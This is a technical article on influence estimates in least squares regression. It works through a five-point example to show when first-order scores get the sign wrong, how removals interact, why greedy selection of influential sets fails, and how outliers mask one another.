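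If the estimate is positive, the actual change is positive and larger, because dividing the estimate by $1-h_i$ makes it no smaller and the other term is a square. The estimate therefore understates how much the point helps. An estimate of zero can also be too low. If $r$ is zero, every estimate is zero, but removing any point that affects the prediction raises the loss.

If the estimate is negative, the two terms have opposite signs and either can be larger in magnitude. So only a harmful score can have the wrong sign. The same argument applies to a loss summed over many test points, because a sum of squares can't be negative either.

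In least squares, every harmful point has a negative first-order score, so anyone looking for harmful points needs to check only the points with negative scores. In the example, these are the points at x = 0 and x = 9, and the check rules out x = 9. Without the check, x = 9 would rank first, because the estimated benefit of removing it is eleven times that of removing x = 0, the point that is actually harmful.

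Koh and colleagues saw an asymmetry of this kind in experiments. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets. From most of the datasets, they removed 1,700 groups of training points, one group at a time, and retrained after each removal. The groups made up between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. In general the estimates had the right sign and were too small, but they weren't reliably too small for groups whose removal was estimated to lower the test loss. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the term for the curvature of the loss, which is never negative, even when the estimate is. The proof above is for least squares and doesn't cover these models, but the squared term has the same role in them.

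Because of this asymmetry, a surprising claim that a training example is harmful deserves a retraining check, since this error can produce such claims, while a surprising claim that an example is helpful doesn't need one in least squares. Koh and Liang, for example, plotted influence scores for a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s and found that many of the harmful training images had the same label as the test image.

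Koh and colleagues note that influence estimates tend to be too small for removing a point and too large for adding one. For example, the line fitted to the other four points, y = x, predicts 6 at x = 6. Suppose the test label is 5. Adding the point at x = 9 lowers the prediction by 2.8, which raises the loss from 1 to 3.24. But the first-order estimate, now based on the fit without the point, is that the prediction will fall by 35 and the loss by 70.

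In this direction, a harmful score is always right, but a helpful one can be wrong. Both cases follow from the fact that a first-order estimate doesn't allow for overshooting, so it can be wrong when it indicates that a change to the training data will lower the test loss, but not when it indicates a rise. If the test label lies between the two predictions, as any label between 3.2 and 6 does here, the estimate from each fit indicates that switching to the other fit would lower the loss. Which estimate is right depends on which side of the midpoint between the predictions the label falls.

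### A point's own loss

Overshooting is impossible if the test point is the removed training point, because removing a point never moves the line towards that point's label. The residual goes from $e_i$ to $e_i/(1-h_i)$, so the squared loss goes from $e_i^2$ to $e_i^2/(1-h_i)^2$.

The general formula gives the same answer. With $r = e_i$ and $c_i = h_i$, the first-order estimate is $2e_i^2h_i$, which can't be negative, and the exact change is

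$$\frac{e_i^2(2h_i-h_i^2)}{(1-h_i)^2}$$

For a training point's own loss, both estimates always have the right sign, but their size may be far off. Removing the point at x = 9 raises the loss on its own label from 0.16 to 25, an increase of 24.84. The first-order estimate is 0.29, and the leverage-corrected estimate is 3.68. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, derive all three expressions and show how the two estimates fail as the leverage $h_i$ approaches 1. The first-order estimate then captures only a fraction of about $2(1-h_i)^2$ of the true change, and the leverage-corrected estimate about $2(1-h_i)$.

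Their subject is privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, and a low loss on the record is evidence that it was. The rise in a record's own loss when it is removed from the training data measures how strong that evidence can be. Only the size of the change matters here, because its sign is known in advance.

The size of the effect also matters in leave-one-out cross-validation, which adds up the squared errors on each point after refitting without it. For the five points, the sum of squared errors is 2.16 for the full fit and 29.19 under cross-validation. Using first-order estimates instead of refitting gives 3.63, which greatly understates the cross-validation error. Koh and colleagues prove that, apart from small higher-order terms, influence estimates of this kind are always too low for the regularized models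 they study. They offer this as an explanation for a downward bias that earlier researchers had observed.

The situation is different when the test point has the same input as the training point but a different label. Rubinstein and Hopkins created this situation by adding a test image from a truck-versus-automobile classification task to the training set with the wrong label. They then estimated how removing the mislabeled copy would change the model's output for that image. Ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate the effect, while their rescaled version was close to the true value.

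In least squares, the score can also have the wrong sign when the training label is wrong. Suppose the label of 4 at x = 9 is a recording error. The fitted value there is 4.4 with the point and 9 without it, so removing the point reduces the loss at x = 9 only if the correct label is above the midpoint, 6.7. If the correct label is 9, the point is harmful and its score has the right sign. If the correct label is 6, the loss is 2.56 with the point and 9 without it, but the score is still negative, at -1.18. An analyst who knew about the recording error might take this score as confirmation that the point is harmful. In this case, however, keeping the wrong label gives a better prediction at x = 9 than removing the point, and correcting the label is best.

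### Removing part of a point's weight

The estimate is correct for the first small reduction in the point's weight. We can see where it goes wrong by following the loss as the weight falls.

As before, removing a fraction $\delta$ of the weight changes the prediction by $-\delta c_ie_i/(1-\delta h_i)$. For the point at x = 9, with the test label at 4, this gives:

| Weight removed | Prediction | Actual loss | Loss by first-order estimate |
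|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| 50% | 3.41 | 0.351 | 0.461 |
| 75% | 3.74 | 0.067 | 0.371 |
| 83.3% | 4.00 | 0 | 0.341 |
| 90% | 4.37 | 0.138 | 0.317 |
| 94.3% | 4.80 | 0.640 | 0.302 |
| 100% | 6.00 | 4.000 | 0.282 |

For most of the removal, including at half weight, the estimate understates the fall in loss. The loss reaches zero when we have removed five-sixths of the weight, where the fitted line goes exactly through the test point. It then rises steeply, returning to its starting value of 0.64 when about 5.7% of the weight is left. Removing that last part raises it to 4.

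In this example, reducing the point's weight by any amount up to 94.3% therefore lowers the test loss, but deleting the point raises it. The label at x = 9 pulls the line too low at x = 6, but without the point the line is too high there by even more. A harmful score justifies giving a point somewhat less weight, but it doesn't justify deleting the point.

For any point that looks harmful, the loss is lowest and then returns to its starting value at

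$$\delta = \frac{|r|}{|c_ie_i|+|r|h_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta = \frac{2|r|}{|c_ie_i|+2|r|h_i}$$

If the second value is less than 1, full removal goes past the break-even level and the sign of the effect reverses. Rearranging that condition gives the leverage threshold again. Requiring the first value to be less than 1 gives a lower threshold, $1-|c_ie_i|/|r|$, which is 0.72 for the point at x = 9. If a point's leverage is between the two thresholds, deleting the point lowers the loss, but removing only part of its weight lowers it more. The point at x = 0 has leverage below both thresholds, so the loss keeps falling until the point is fully removed.

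The five-sixths figure depends on a single test label and would change with a different label, so it is not a recommended weight. Tuning training weights this way would fit the model to the test point, and zero loss there would not be evidence of accurate predictions elsewhere.

The loss rises so steeply at the end because the fit becomes much more sensitive to the point as its weight disappears. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) sets the partial-weight formula as an exercise and gives its derivative at zero and full weight. The coefficients change faster at zero weight than at full weight by a factor of $1/(1-h_i)^2$, which is about 156 at a leverage of 0.92. Even a small weight on an isolated point keeps the fitted line close to it, because the other four inputs are bunched together and do little to fix the line's slope.

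Adding higher derivatives slowly improves the estimated prediction, but at first it makes the estimated change in loss worse. Expanding the loss to second order in the removed weight moves the estimate from -0.358 to -0.638. The estimate keeps getting worse until the seventh order, where it reaches -1.18, an impossible drop, and its sign isn't right until the nineteenth. Expanding only the prediction and substituting the result into the squared loss works sooner, but still takes eleven terms.

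## How often the reversal occurs, and whether a point helps on average

For the point at x = 9, the first-order estimate has the wrong sign for every test label between 3.2 and 4.6. Estimating how often a label falls in such an interval requires a model of the noise. If the straight line is the correct model, removing a point never lowers the expected test loss. But in any one dataset, nearly half of the points can make a given prediction worse.

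### When the line is correct

The formulas below follow by elementary steps from these assumptions. Every label, in training and at the test input, equals $x'\beta$ plus noise, where $x$ is the input and $\beta$ holds the true coefficients. The noise terms are independent and normal, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The inputs are fixed, there are more training points than coefficients, and no training point has leverage 1.

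The change in test loss, $p_i^2 - 2rp_i$, depends on the test residual $r$ and the prediction change $p_i$, which are both random with mean zero. The test residual combines the noise in the test label with the error in the fitted prediction. Its variance is $\sigma^2(1+h_t)$, where $h_t = x_t'(X'X)^{-1}x_t$ is the leverage formula applied to the test input (0.38 at x = 6). The prediction change is a multiple of the training residual $e_i$, which has variance $\sigma^2(1-h_i)$, so $p_i$ has variance $\sigma^2c_i^2/(1-h_i)$.

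The quantities $r$ and $p_i$ are also independent, because $r$ depends only on the fitted coefficients and the new label, and $p_i$ depends only on the training residuals. The coefficients and residuals are both linear in the labels, and their covariance is zero, which implies independence for normal variables, as shown in The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Independence of estimated parameters and residuals in multiple linear regression*.

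The mean of $rp_i$ is therefore zero, and the mean change in loss is just the mean of $p_i^2$:

$$\frac{\sigma^2c_i^2}{1-h_i}$$

Removing a training point never lowers the expected squared error of a prediction, and leaves it unchanged only if the point has no weight in that prediction. Removing the point at x = 9 raises the expected squared error at x = 6 from $1.38\sigma^2$ to $5.30\sigma^2$, while removing the point at x = 3 adds only $0.05\sigma^2$. The noise doesn't need to be normal, because uncorrelated noise with equal variances is enough to make the mean of $rp_i$ zero.

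The same quantity is the increase in the variance of the fitted prediction when the point is removed. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) scores a point by half the logarithm of the ratio of the predictive variance after removal to the predictive variance before it. Removal can't reduce the variance in this setting, so the score measures how informative a point is but can't mark it as harmful. The paper contrasts it with a signed score based on influence functions.

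Averaging over random inputs doesn't change the conclusion for squared loss. The argument above doesn't apply when the noise variance must also be estimated and the loss is log loss (minus the log of the probability density given to the new label). For that case, *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) proves that more data still helps on average in linear regression with normal inputs and errors. GPT-5.2 Pro produced the paper's proofs, which answer, for several standard models, a question about maximum likelihood under a correct model that Loog and Viering posed in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022).

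### The chance of a wrong sign

Removal lowers the loss when $p_i$ lies between 0 and $2r$. Let $\rho$ be the standard deviation of $p_i$ divided by that of $r$:

$$\rho = \frac{|c_i|}{\sqrt{(1-h_i)(1+h_t)}}$$

Divide $p_i$ and $r$ by their standard deviations and plot the results as the two coordinates of a point in the plane. Because they are independent standard normals, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The point is harmful if the two coordinates have the same sign and their ratio is below $2/\rho$. The directions that satisfy this form two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arctan(2/\rho)$. Out of a full turn of $2\pi$, they give

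$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{2}{\rho}$$

The first-order score says "harmful" whenever $r$ and $p_i$ have the same sign, which happens half the time. It is wrong in the part of that half where the prediction overshoots by too much:

$$P(\text{wrongly scored harmful}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\rho}{2}$$

The noise variance cancels, so both probabilities depend only on the inputs. For the test input at x = 6 they are:

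| Removed point | $\rho$ | Mean change in loss | Chance that it is harmful | Chance of a wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.02 | $0.0006\sigma^2$ | 49.7% | 0.3% |
| x = 1 | 0.08 | $0.009\sigma^2$ | 48.7% | 1.3% |
| x = 2 | 0.13 | $0.025\sigma^2$ | 47.9% | 2.1% |
| x = 3 | 0.19 | $0.05\sigma^2$ | 47.0% | 3.0% |
| x = 9 | 1.69 | $3.92\sigma^2$ | 27.7% | 22.3% |

A harmful score is wrong about 45% of the time for the point at x = 9 (22.3% out of 50%) and about 6% of the time for the point at x = 3.

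These figures are for repeated draws of new labels at the same inputs. The labels in the example don't look much like such a draw. The label at x = 9 is 5 below the line through the other four points, which is five standard errors if we estimate the noise from those four. Because four points give only a rough estimate of the noise, a gap that large would still occur about 4% of the time.

Leverage alone puts a ceiling on the chance of a wrong score. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $c_i^2$ is at most $h_ih_t$, and $h_t/(1+h_t)$ is less than 1, so

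$$\rho < \sqrt{\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}}$$

whatever the test input. The chance of a wrong score is therefore at most about 5% at a leverage of 0.1, 15% at 0.5 and 31% at 0.9. For the point at x = 9 the ceiling is 33%. The actual chance is zero for a test input at x = 4/3, where the point has no weight, and approaches 31% as the test input moves far to the right.

Low leverage still doesn't guarantee that a particular score is right, but the ceiling limits how often it is wrong.

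### Harmful points without bad labels

Every point in the table helps on average, but four of the five each have a nearly 50% chance of being harmful. The expected number of harmful points is 2.2, even though under the assumptions no point is mislabelled.

The mean effect is small compared with the variation around it. If the test label is above the prediction, removing any point that was pulling the prediction down moves the prediction toward the label. About half of the points pull it down, and removing one of them won't make the prediction overshoot unless that point has a large effect.

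A large test set doesn't fix this. It averages out the noise in the test labels, but all the test predictions share the same errors in the coefficients. Suppose we estimate a mean from 100 measurements and the sample mean is slightly too high. Removing any measurement above the sample mean lowers the estimate, usually bringing it closer to the true mean. By the same wedge argument, each measurement has a 48% chance of being harmful even if we measure the loss over the whole population.

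What if we average over the other training labels but keep the point's own noise $\varepsilon_i$ fixed? That noise adds $c_i^2\varepsilon_i^2$ to the expected squared error of the full fit, where a typical draw would add $c_i^2\sigma^2$, and it adds nothing to the error of the fit without the point. The mean change in loss on removal becomes

$$c_i^2\left[\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{1-h_i}\right)-\varepsilon_i^2\right]$$

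A low-leverage point is harmful on average if its squared noise is more than twice the noise variance. Covert, Ji and colleagues derived this threshold for large samples with normal inputs in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024). Kwon, Rivas and Zou had already found the version that includes leverage in *Efficient Computation and Analysis of Distributional Shapley Values* (2020), as part of a formula that averages a point's contribution over training sets of many sizes.

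With normal noise, about 16% of low-leverage points exceed the threshold, meaning their labels are bad enough to do harm in a typical dataset. The bracket has the same sign at every test input. Far more points, nearly half, harm a given prediction in a given dataset. The threshold is much higher at high leverage. The label at x = 9 would have to be off by more than $3.7\sigma$ to exceed it, which happens about once in 4,000 draws. Without that point, the slope is so uncertain that even a poor label there is better than none.

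A single score is therefore weak evidence of whether a point is good data. Covert and colleagues repeatedly added the same example to different training sets of the same size and often found that it helped in some and hurt in others. *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, which concerns attribution for language models, similarly notes that the sign of a score is widely used to judge whether a point is useful, although it can flip when the rest of the dataset changes.

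### Larger datasets

The squared cross-leverages always add up to $h_t$ (in the example, 0.0004 + 0.0064 + 0.0196 + 0.04 + 0.3136 = 0.38), so with n training points, the typical size of $c_i$ is $\sqrt{h_t/n}$.

Suppose the inputs are random draws from a distribution without heavy tails, and $n$ is much larger than the number of coefficients, $d$. Then every leverage is close to $d/n$, as is $h_t$ for a typical test input, so $\rho$ is about $\sqrt{d}/n$. With 100 coefficients and 10,000 points, $\rho$ is about 0.001 and the chance of a wrong score is about 0.016% per point. The upper bound from leverage is 1.6%, a hundred times higher, because it covers a test input in the worst possible direction.

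If the inputs are normal, this comes to an average of 1.3 wrong scores per test prediction, among about 5,000 harmful scores. The wrong scores are spread very unevenly across test points, because a reversal requires $|p_i|$ to exceed $2|r|$, and here $p_i$ is typically about a thousandth of $\sigma$. Most test points have none, but one that the model predicts almost perfectly can have hundreds or thousands. These reversals are all tiny. A large reversal like the one at x = 9 requires an isolated input, which the assumption about tails rules out.

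Reversals remain rare even when d is a sizeable fraction of n and leverages are no longer small. With 10,000 points, 5,000 coefficients and normal inputs, each leverage is about 0.5, but $\rho$ is only about 0.01 and the chance of a wrong score is about 0.16%. The weight in each prediction is spread over thousands of points, so no single point changes the prediction much.

*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) studies the size of the effects in this setting, where n and d grow in proportion. The analysis covers linear models with a convex loss, a ridge penalty (which discourages large coefficients) and inputs with independent standard normal entries. The measure is n times the squared length of the change in the coefficients when one point is removed. For test inputs from the same distribution, that squared length equals the average of $p_i^2$ over test inputs,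 so the measure reflects how much a point matters to predictions in general.

Cui proved that the distribution of the measure across the training points converges to a fixed curve, which can be calculated without retraining. In a simulation of logistic regression with 4,000 coefficients and 8,000 training points, the calculated curve agreed well with the actual effects. Most points had low to moderate influence, and larger values quickly became rarer.

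For squared loss, the curve is a rescaled chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared normal variable. This probably follows from the removal formula. With inputs like these, all the leverages are nearly equal, so the effects differ in size almost entirely because of the residuals, which are normal. Under this distribution, the total squared change is moderately concentrated, with the most influential tenth of the points accounting for about 44% of it. In the five-point example, the point at x = 9 alone accounts for over 99% of the total squared change in the prediction at x = 6.

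The scale of the distribution is proportional to the mean squared test error, so a model that predicts better depends less on individual points. The squared-loss result is less secure than the main theorem because it relies on a conjecture when labels are noisy, and because squared loss violates one of the theorem's assumptions, although Cui expects that restriction to be purely technical. The result concerns only the size of the change, so it can't show which points help.

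### When the model is wrong

The claim that every point helps on average can fail even if the line is correct, because least squares gives a noisy label the same weight in the fit as a precise one. Suppose one point's label is noisier than the others. Replacing $\varepsilon_i^2$ in the formula above with that point's own noise variance shows that removing the point lowers the expected loss if its noise variance is more than $1+1/(1-h_i)$ times that of the others. This threshold is about 2 at low leverage and 13.5 for the point at x = 9.

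When a linear model can't match the true relationship, adding training data can raise the expected test loss even without noise. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) constructed examples of this in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*. The simplest has only two possible data points, (0.1, 1) and (1, 1), and the second appears on average once in 100,000 draws. The model is a line through the origin. A slope of 10 fits the common point exactly and a slope of 1 fits the rare one, but no slope fits both.

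Nearly every small training set contains only the common point, so the fitted slope is 10 and the only error is on rare test cases. If one rare point does get in, alongside m common ones, it pulls the slope down and causes a squared error of

$$\frac{0.81}{(1+0.01m)^2}$$

on the common point. The rare input is ten times as far from the origin, so it takes about a hundred common points to match its pull. Up to that size, adding data increases the chance of drawing a rare point faster than it reduces the damage. For this example, the expected loss works out at about 0.00082 with one training point and 0.00101 with 99, a rise of nearly a quarter. After that it falls, towards 0.00081.

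For a training set with one rare point and 98 common ones, the expected loss is about 0.21. Removing the rare point reduces it to 0.0008, even though the point's label is exactly right and its leverage is only about 0.5. The point does harm because the model has no intercept and so can't fit both kinds of point. With an intercept, a flat line at 1 would fit both.

The earlier proof fails when the model is wrong, because it requires $rp_i$ to average zero. The residuals of a wrong model follow a pattern, not just noise, and the errors on test points can follow the same pattern. When they do, the training residual helps predict the test residual, and the mean of $2rp_i$ can exceed that of $p_i^2$.

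Loog and colleagues proved that, for least squares without an intercept, for any training-set size n, however large, there is a distribution on which the expected loss rises from n points to n + 1. As n grows, the proof moves the common input closer to the origin, so that more common points are needed to outweigh the rare one. Because the distribution changes with n, the theorem doesn't show that the loss keeps rising on any one problem. According to Loog and Viering, the loss eventually falls again in these examples.

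Adding an intercept doesn't remove the problem. Loog and colleagues also calculated the expected loss for a line with an intercept and three possible data points, (1, 1), (0.1, -1) and (-1, 1), with probabilities of 1%, 1% and 98%. The loss again rises over part of the range of training-set sizes. They had no theorem for this case.

These distributions are artificial, and it is hard to tell how often least squares behaves this way on real data. The closest large survey covers classifiers. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) trained a range of standard classifiers on growing samples from 72 curated datasets. In about 11% of the learning curves, the error rate was significantly higher at some larger sample size than at a smaller one, although up to 5% could be false alarms. Some of these rises have other causes, such as a model having about as many parameters as training points, or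 being trained on one loss and evaluated on another. Decision trees rarely had badly behaved curves, while linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of least squares, had them in more than a third of cases.

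## How removing one point reverses the effect of another

The effect of removing a point on a prediction can change sign if another point has already been removed. Removing the point at x = 3 from the full dataset lowers the prediction at x = 6 from 3.2 to 3.0. But if we first remove the point at x = 9, removing the point at x = 3 raises the prediction from 6 to 7.07. Both results come from exact refits, so estimation error can't explain the reversal.

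### What the first removal changes

Point i's effect on the prediction, $-c_ie_i/(1-h_i)$, depends on its residual $e_i$, its cross-leverage $c_i$ and its leverage $h_i$. To find its effect after point j is removed, we compute these three quantities from the fit without j.

Removing j changes the coefficients by $-A^{-1}x_je_j/(1-h_j)$, so it changes the fitted value at point i by $-h_{ij}e_j/(1-h_j)$, where $h_{ij} = x_i'A^{-1}x_j$ is the cross-leverage between the two training points. The residual changes by the same amount in the other direction:

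$$e_i \;\to\; e_i + \frac{h_{ij}\,e_j}{1-h_j}$$

The other two updates come from the Sherman-Morrison inverse. Multiplying it by $x_i$ on the right, and by $x_t'$ or $x_i'$ on the left, gives

$$c_i \;\to\; c_i + \frac{c_j\,h_{ij}}{1-h_j} \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_i \;\to\; h_i + \frac{h_{ij}^2}{1-h_j}$$

Removing point j can raise point i's leverage but not lower it. The leverage stays below 1 as long as the points left after both removals still determine a unique fit, so it doesn't affect the sign of i's effect. If point i has an effect before j is removed, that effect therefore reverses when exactly one of the other two quantities, i's residual and its cross-leverage with the test input, changes sign. If both change sign, the direction stays the same. If $h_{ij} = 0$, none of the three quantities changes, so i's effect doesn't change either.

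For the point at x = 9, $e_j/(1-h_j)$ is -5 and $c_j/(1-h_j)$ is 7. Removing it therefore changes the other residuals by $-5h_{ij}$ and their weights in the prediction by $7h_{ij}$:

| Point | $h_{ij}$ with x = 9 | Residual | Weight at x = 6 | Leverage | Effect of removal on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | -0.16 | -1.0 → -0.2 | 0.02 → -1.10 | 0.38 → 0.70 | +0.032 → -0.733 |
| x = 1 | -0.04 | 0 → 0.2 | 0.08 → -0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0 → +0.057 |
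| x = 2 | 0.08 | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.14 → 0.70 | 0.22 → 0.30 | -0.108 → -0.200 |
| x = 3 | 0.20 | 0.8 → -0.2 | 0.20 → 1.60 | 0.20 → 0.70 | -0.200 → +1.067 |

Removing the point at x = 9 reverses the estimated effects of two other points, for different reasons. The effect of the point at x = 3 reverses because its residual changes sign. Its label is 2.8, which is above the line fitted to all the points (2.0) but below the line fitted without the point at x = 9 (3.0). A residual changes sign whenever the label lies between the two fitted values.

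The lines fitted with and without the point at x = 0 cross at x = 6.33, but after the point at x = 9 is removed, they cross at x = 2.33. For any test input between these values, the removal changes the weight of the point at x = 0 from positive to negative. The residual at x = 0 stays negative, so the point's estimated effect on the prediction reverses.

Removing the point at x = 9 can reverse the estimated effects of other points because it has high leverage. Its cross-leverage with the point at x = 3 is only 0.2, but the factor $1/(1-h_j)$ makes the changes from removing it 12.5 times larger.

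The effects on the test loss follow a different pattern, because removing the point at x = 9 also changes the test residual from $r$ to $r - p_j$, here from 0.8 to -2. The point at x = 3 is helpful both before and after this removal. Without the point at x = 9, removing the point at x = 3 raises the loss from 4 to 9.40. Its effect on the prediction has reversed, but the prediction is now on the other side of the label. The point at x = 2 changes from helpful to harmful. Removing it lowers the prediction in both cases, which raises the loss from 0.64 to 0.82 in the full data but lowers it from 4 to 3.24 without the point at x = 9.

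### The joint effect of two removals

Removing the points at x = 3 and x = 9 together raises the prediction by 3.87, from 3.2 to 7.07. Removing each point alone changes the prediction by -0.2 and +2.8 respectively, which adds up to 2.6. The difference of 1.27 is the interaction between the two removals, and it doesn't depend on their order. Removing the point at x = 9 after the point at x = 3 therefore raises the prediction by 2.8 + 1.27 = 4.07.

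Removing one point reverses the effect of another only if their interaction has the opposite sign to that effect and is larger in magnitude. The effect of the point at x = 3 is -0.2, which is much easier to reverse than the 2.8 of the point at x = 9. Removing the point at x = 9 therefore reverses the effect of the point at x = 3, but removing the point at x = 3 does not reverse the effect of the point at x = 9.

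Hu and colleagues give a formula for the joint effect. With ordinary residuals, it is

$$p_{\{i,j\}} = \frac{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)(p_i+p_j) - h_{ij}(c_ie_j+c_je_i)}{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)-h_{ij}^2}$$

If $h_{ij}$ is zero, this is the sum of the separate effects. Otherwise, it differs from that sum in two ways. The $h_{ij}^2$ in the denominator inflates the result, which Hu and colleagues call amplification. The cross terms in the numerator can offset the separate effects, which they call cancellation. For the points at x = 3 and x = 9, the smaller denominator multiplies the sum of 2.6 by 2.67, giving 6.93, and the cross terms then subtract 3.07.

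*Testing Most Influential Sets* gives a similar formula for a removed set of any size. The set's influence on the coefficients is the inverse matrix for the remaining points times the sum of $x_ie_i$ over the removed points, where the residuals $e_i$ come from the full fit. Removing the set changes the coefficients by minus this amount. Using the full data's inverse instead gives the sum of the first-order estimates, so the error of that sum comes entirely from the change in the inverse.

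### Cancellation and amplification

Suppose we want to raise the prediction at x = 6 as much as possible by removing at most two points. The best pair to remove is x = 9 and x = 3, although x = 3 has the most negative individual effect of all five points. The method Hu and colleagues call leverage-adjusted greedy selection misses this pair because it calculates every exact individual effect and takes the two largest. It selects x = 9 (+2.8) and x = 0 (+0.032), the only two points with positive effects. Removing both gives a prediction of 5.27, lower than the 6 we get by removing x = 9 alone.

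Hu and colleagues prove that such failures aren't limited to one dataset. They use the construction from their single-point result, in which only the first and last labels lie off a plane. In Theorem 3.6, they show that if the first and last points have a nonzero cross-leverage, some ratio of the two label errors makes the method fail for pairs. They note that the method works when all cross-leverages between training points are zero. This essentially never happens with an intercept, because each point's leverage and its cross-leverages with the other points add up to 1, so its cross-leverages can't all be zero unless its leverage is 1.

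Amplification is clearest with duplicates. Add a second copy of (9, 4) to the dataset, which lowers the prediction at x = 6 to 3.08. Each copy now has a leverage of 0.48, and removing one of them raises the prediction by only 0.117, because the other still holds the line down. Removing both raises it by 2.92, which is 25 times as much. For m copies of a point, Hu and colleagues prove that the joint effect is

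$$\frac{m(1-h_i)}{1-mh_i}$$

times the effect of removing one copy. This ratio is always greater than m, and it has no upper limit as $h_i$ approaches 1/m.

Their Theorem 3.5 uses this to give another case where greedy selection fails. The first and last points each appear m times, and the first has higher leverage. For some ratio of label errors, removing one copy of the last point has a larger effect than removing one copy of the first. The method therefore selects all the copies of the last point, even though removing the copies of the first would have raised the prediction more.

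### Refitting after each removal

A natural remedy is to remove the most influential point, refit the model, recalculate every effect and choose the next point. Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma proposed this for regression in 2021, and Hu and colleagues call it the adaptive greedy algorithm. In the five-point dataset, it removes the point at x = 9 first. After the refit, the point at x = 3 has the largest effect (+1.07), so the algorithm removes it next, which gives the best pair.

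Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which the adaptive algorithm always finds the best set of at most two points. It assumes that the labels follow the same construction, that the first and last points both have positive individual effects, that removing both raises the prediction less than removing the last one alone, and that the last point belongs to the best set.

The proof relies on Proposition 4.1, which has a misprint. The proposition gives the sign of the effect of removing point *i* after point *n*, the most influential one. As printed, it says this sign matches that of the joint effect minus the effect of removing *i* alone. The subtracted term should be the effect of removing *n* alone, as in the appendix proof. For example, removing the points at x = 0 and x = 9 together has an effect of 2.07, and removing x = 9 alone has an effect of 2.8. The difference, -0.73, is the effect of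 removing x = 0 second. The printed version gives +2.03, which is the effect of removing x = 9 second.

With the index corrected, the two quantities are equal, not just alike in sign, because the joint effect is the effect of removing the first point plus the effect of then removing the second. The proposition's other claim also follows, that ranking the remaining points by their effects after n is removed correctly ranks the pairs that include n, since all these pairs share the same first effect.

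The theorem's last condition matters because the algorithm never restores a point it has removed. In the dataset with two copies of (9, 4), moving the test input to x = 5 gives the point at x = 0 the largest individual effect, +0.19 compared with +0.09 for each copy. The algorithm removes that point and then the point at x = 1, which raises the prediction by 0.37 in total, whereas removing the two copies would have raised it by 2.29. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives a five-point example of the same problem for sets of three. The best set is the three leftmost points, whose removal makes the fitted line flat, but the most influential single point is not among them.

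Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible effect when each extra removal adds less the more points have already been removed. Amplification violates this condition. At x = 6, removing the second copy adds 24 times as much as removing the first. Hu and colleagues suggest using second-order estimates to better capture clusters of similar points. For the two copies, however, the second-order estimate of the joint effect is 0.24, compared with 0.12 at first order and an actual effect of 2.92.

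Hu and colleagues tested the adaptive algorithm on a dataset of 1,030 concrete samples, with eight features and compressive strength as the label. They set aside 50 samples as test points and tried to raise the prediction for each one by removing training points. At every set size they tried, the adaptive algorithm raised the predictions more on average than selecting points by their individual effects did, and it did better on more of the test points.

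They also built a dataset of 1,000 points to produce cancellation. It included two clusters of 50 points at the same input, one with labels too high and the other with labels too low. The two algorithms performed about equally up to 50 removals, roughly the size of one cluster. Beyond that, the adaptive algorithm was clearly better.

### Masking

One outlier can hide another, an effect statisticians call masking. In the original dataset, Cook's distance for the point at x = 9 is about 16. When we add the second copy, it falls to 0.07 for each copy. The largest distance is now 0.87, for the point at x = 0, although that point is only 0.2 away from the line through the first four points. The copies mask each other, and they also make a good point look suspicious, which is a related problem called swamping.

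Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, trace work on masking to the 1970s. Two of the studies they cite, from 1988 and 1995, examined deleting pairs of points and found that masking depends on the points' residuals, leverages and cross-leverage, as in the two-point formula. In 1980, Belsley, Kuh and Welsch suggested removing outliers one at a time. Atkinson's 1986 remedy was to find possible outliers with a more robust kind of regression, then check them with single-point measures.

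Huang and colleagues tested whether current methods still suffer from masking. They asked whether dropping at most about 1% of the data can reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. The formulas above apply to coefficients too. A method fails if dropping some set that small would reverse the sign, but dropping the points the method suggests and refitting doesn't.

They generated three datasets to isolate different causes of failure, and took three from real studies. The table compares dropping the points with the largest first-order scores with the adaptive algorithm, using exact effects:

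| Dataset | Removals allowed | Coefficient, all data | After dropping the top first-order scores | After adaptive removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme outlier | 1 of 1,001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | -1.00 |
| Small group far away | 10 of 1,010 | 0.59 | 0.28 | -0.99 |
| Small group, other inputs nearly equal | 10 of 1,010 | 8.45 | 5.38 | -1.05 |
| Two genes in mouse brain cells | 656 of 65,539 | 0.536 | 0.355 | -0.003 |
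| House price and pool area | 3 of 340 | 208 | 40 | -7 |
| Sparrow measurements | 1 of about 130 | -0.69 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the first dataset, 1,000 points follow a line with a slope of -1, and one outlier at (1,000,000, 1,000,000) changes the fitted slope to +1. The outlier's residual is so small that an ordinary point gets a higher first-order score. Ranking points by their exact individual effects solves this case, since leverage is the only problem.

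It doesn't solve the next two datasets, where masking is the problem. In the second dataset, ten points around x = 25 give the line a positive slope, although the slope is negative both within that group and among the other 1,000 points. Under both rankings, the points removed were eight of the ten distant points and two ordinary ones, and the two distant points left behind kept the slope positive. Huang and colleagues also prove that, for a line through the origin, the sum of two neighbouring outliers' individual effects tends to zero as they move away together, while their joint effect generally doesn't.

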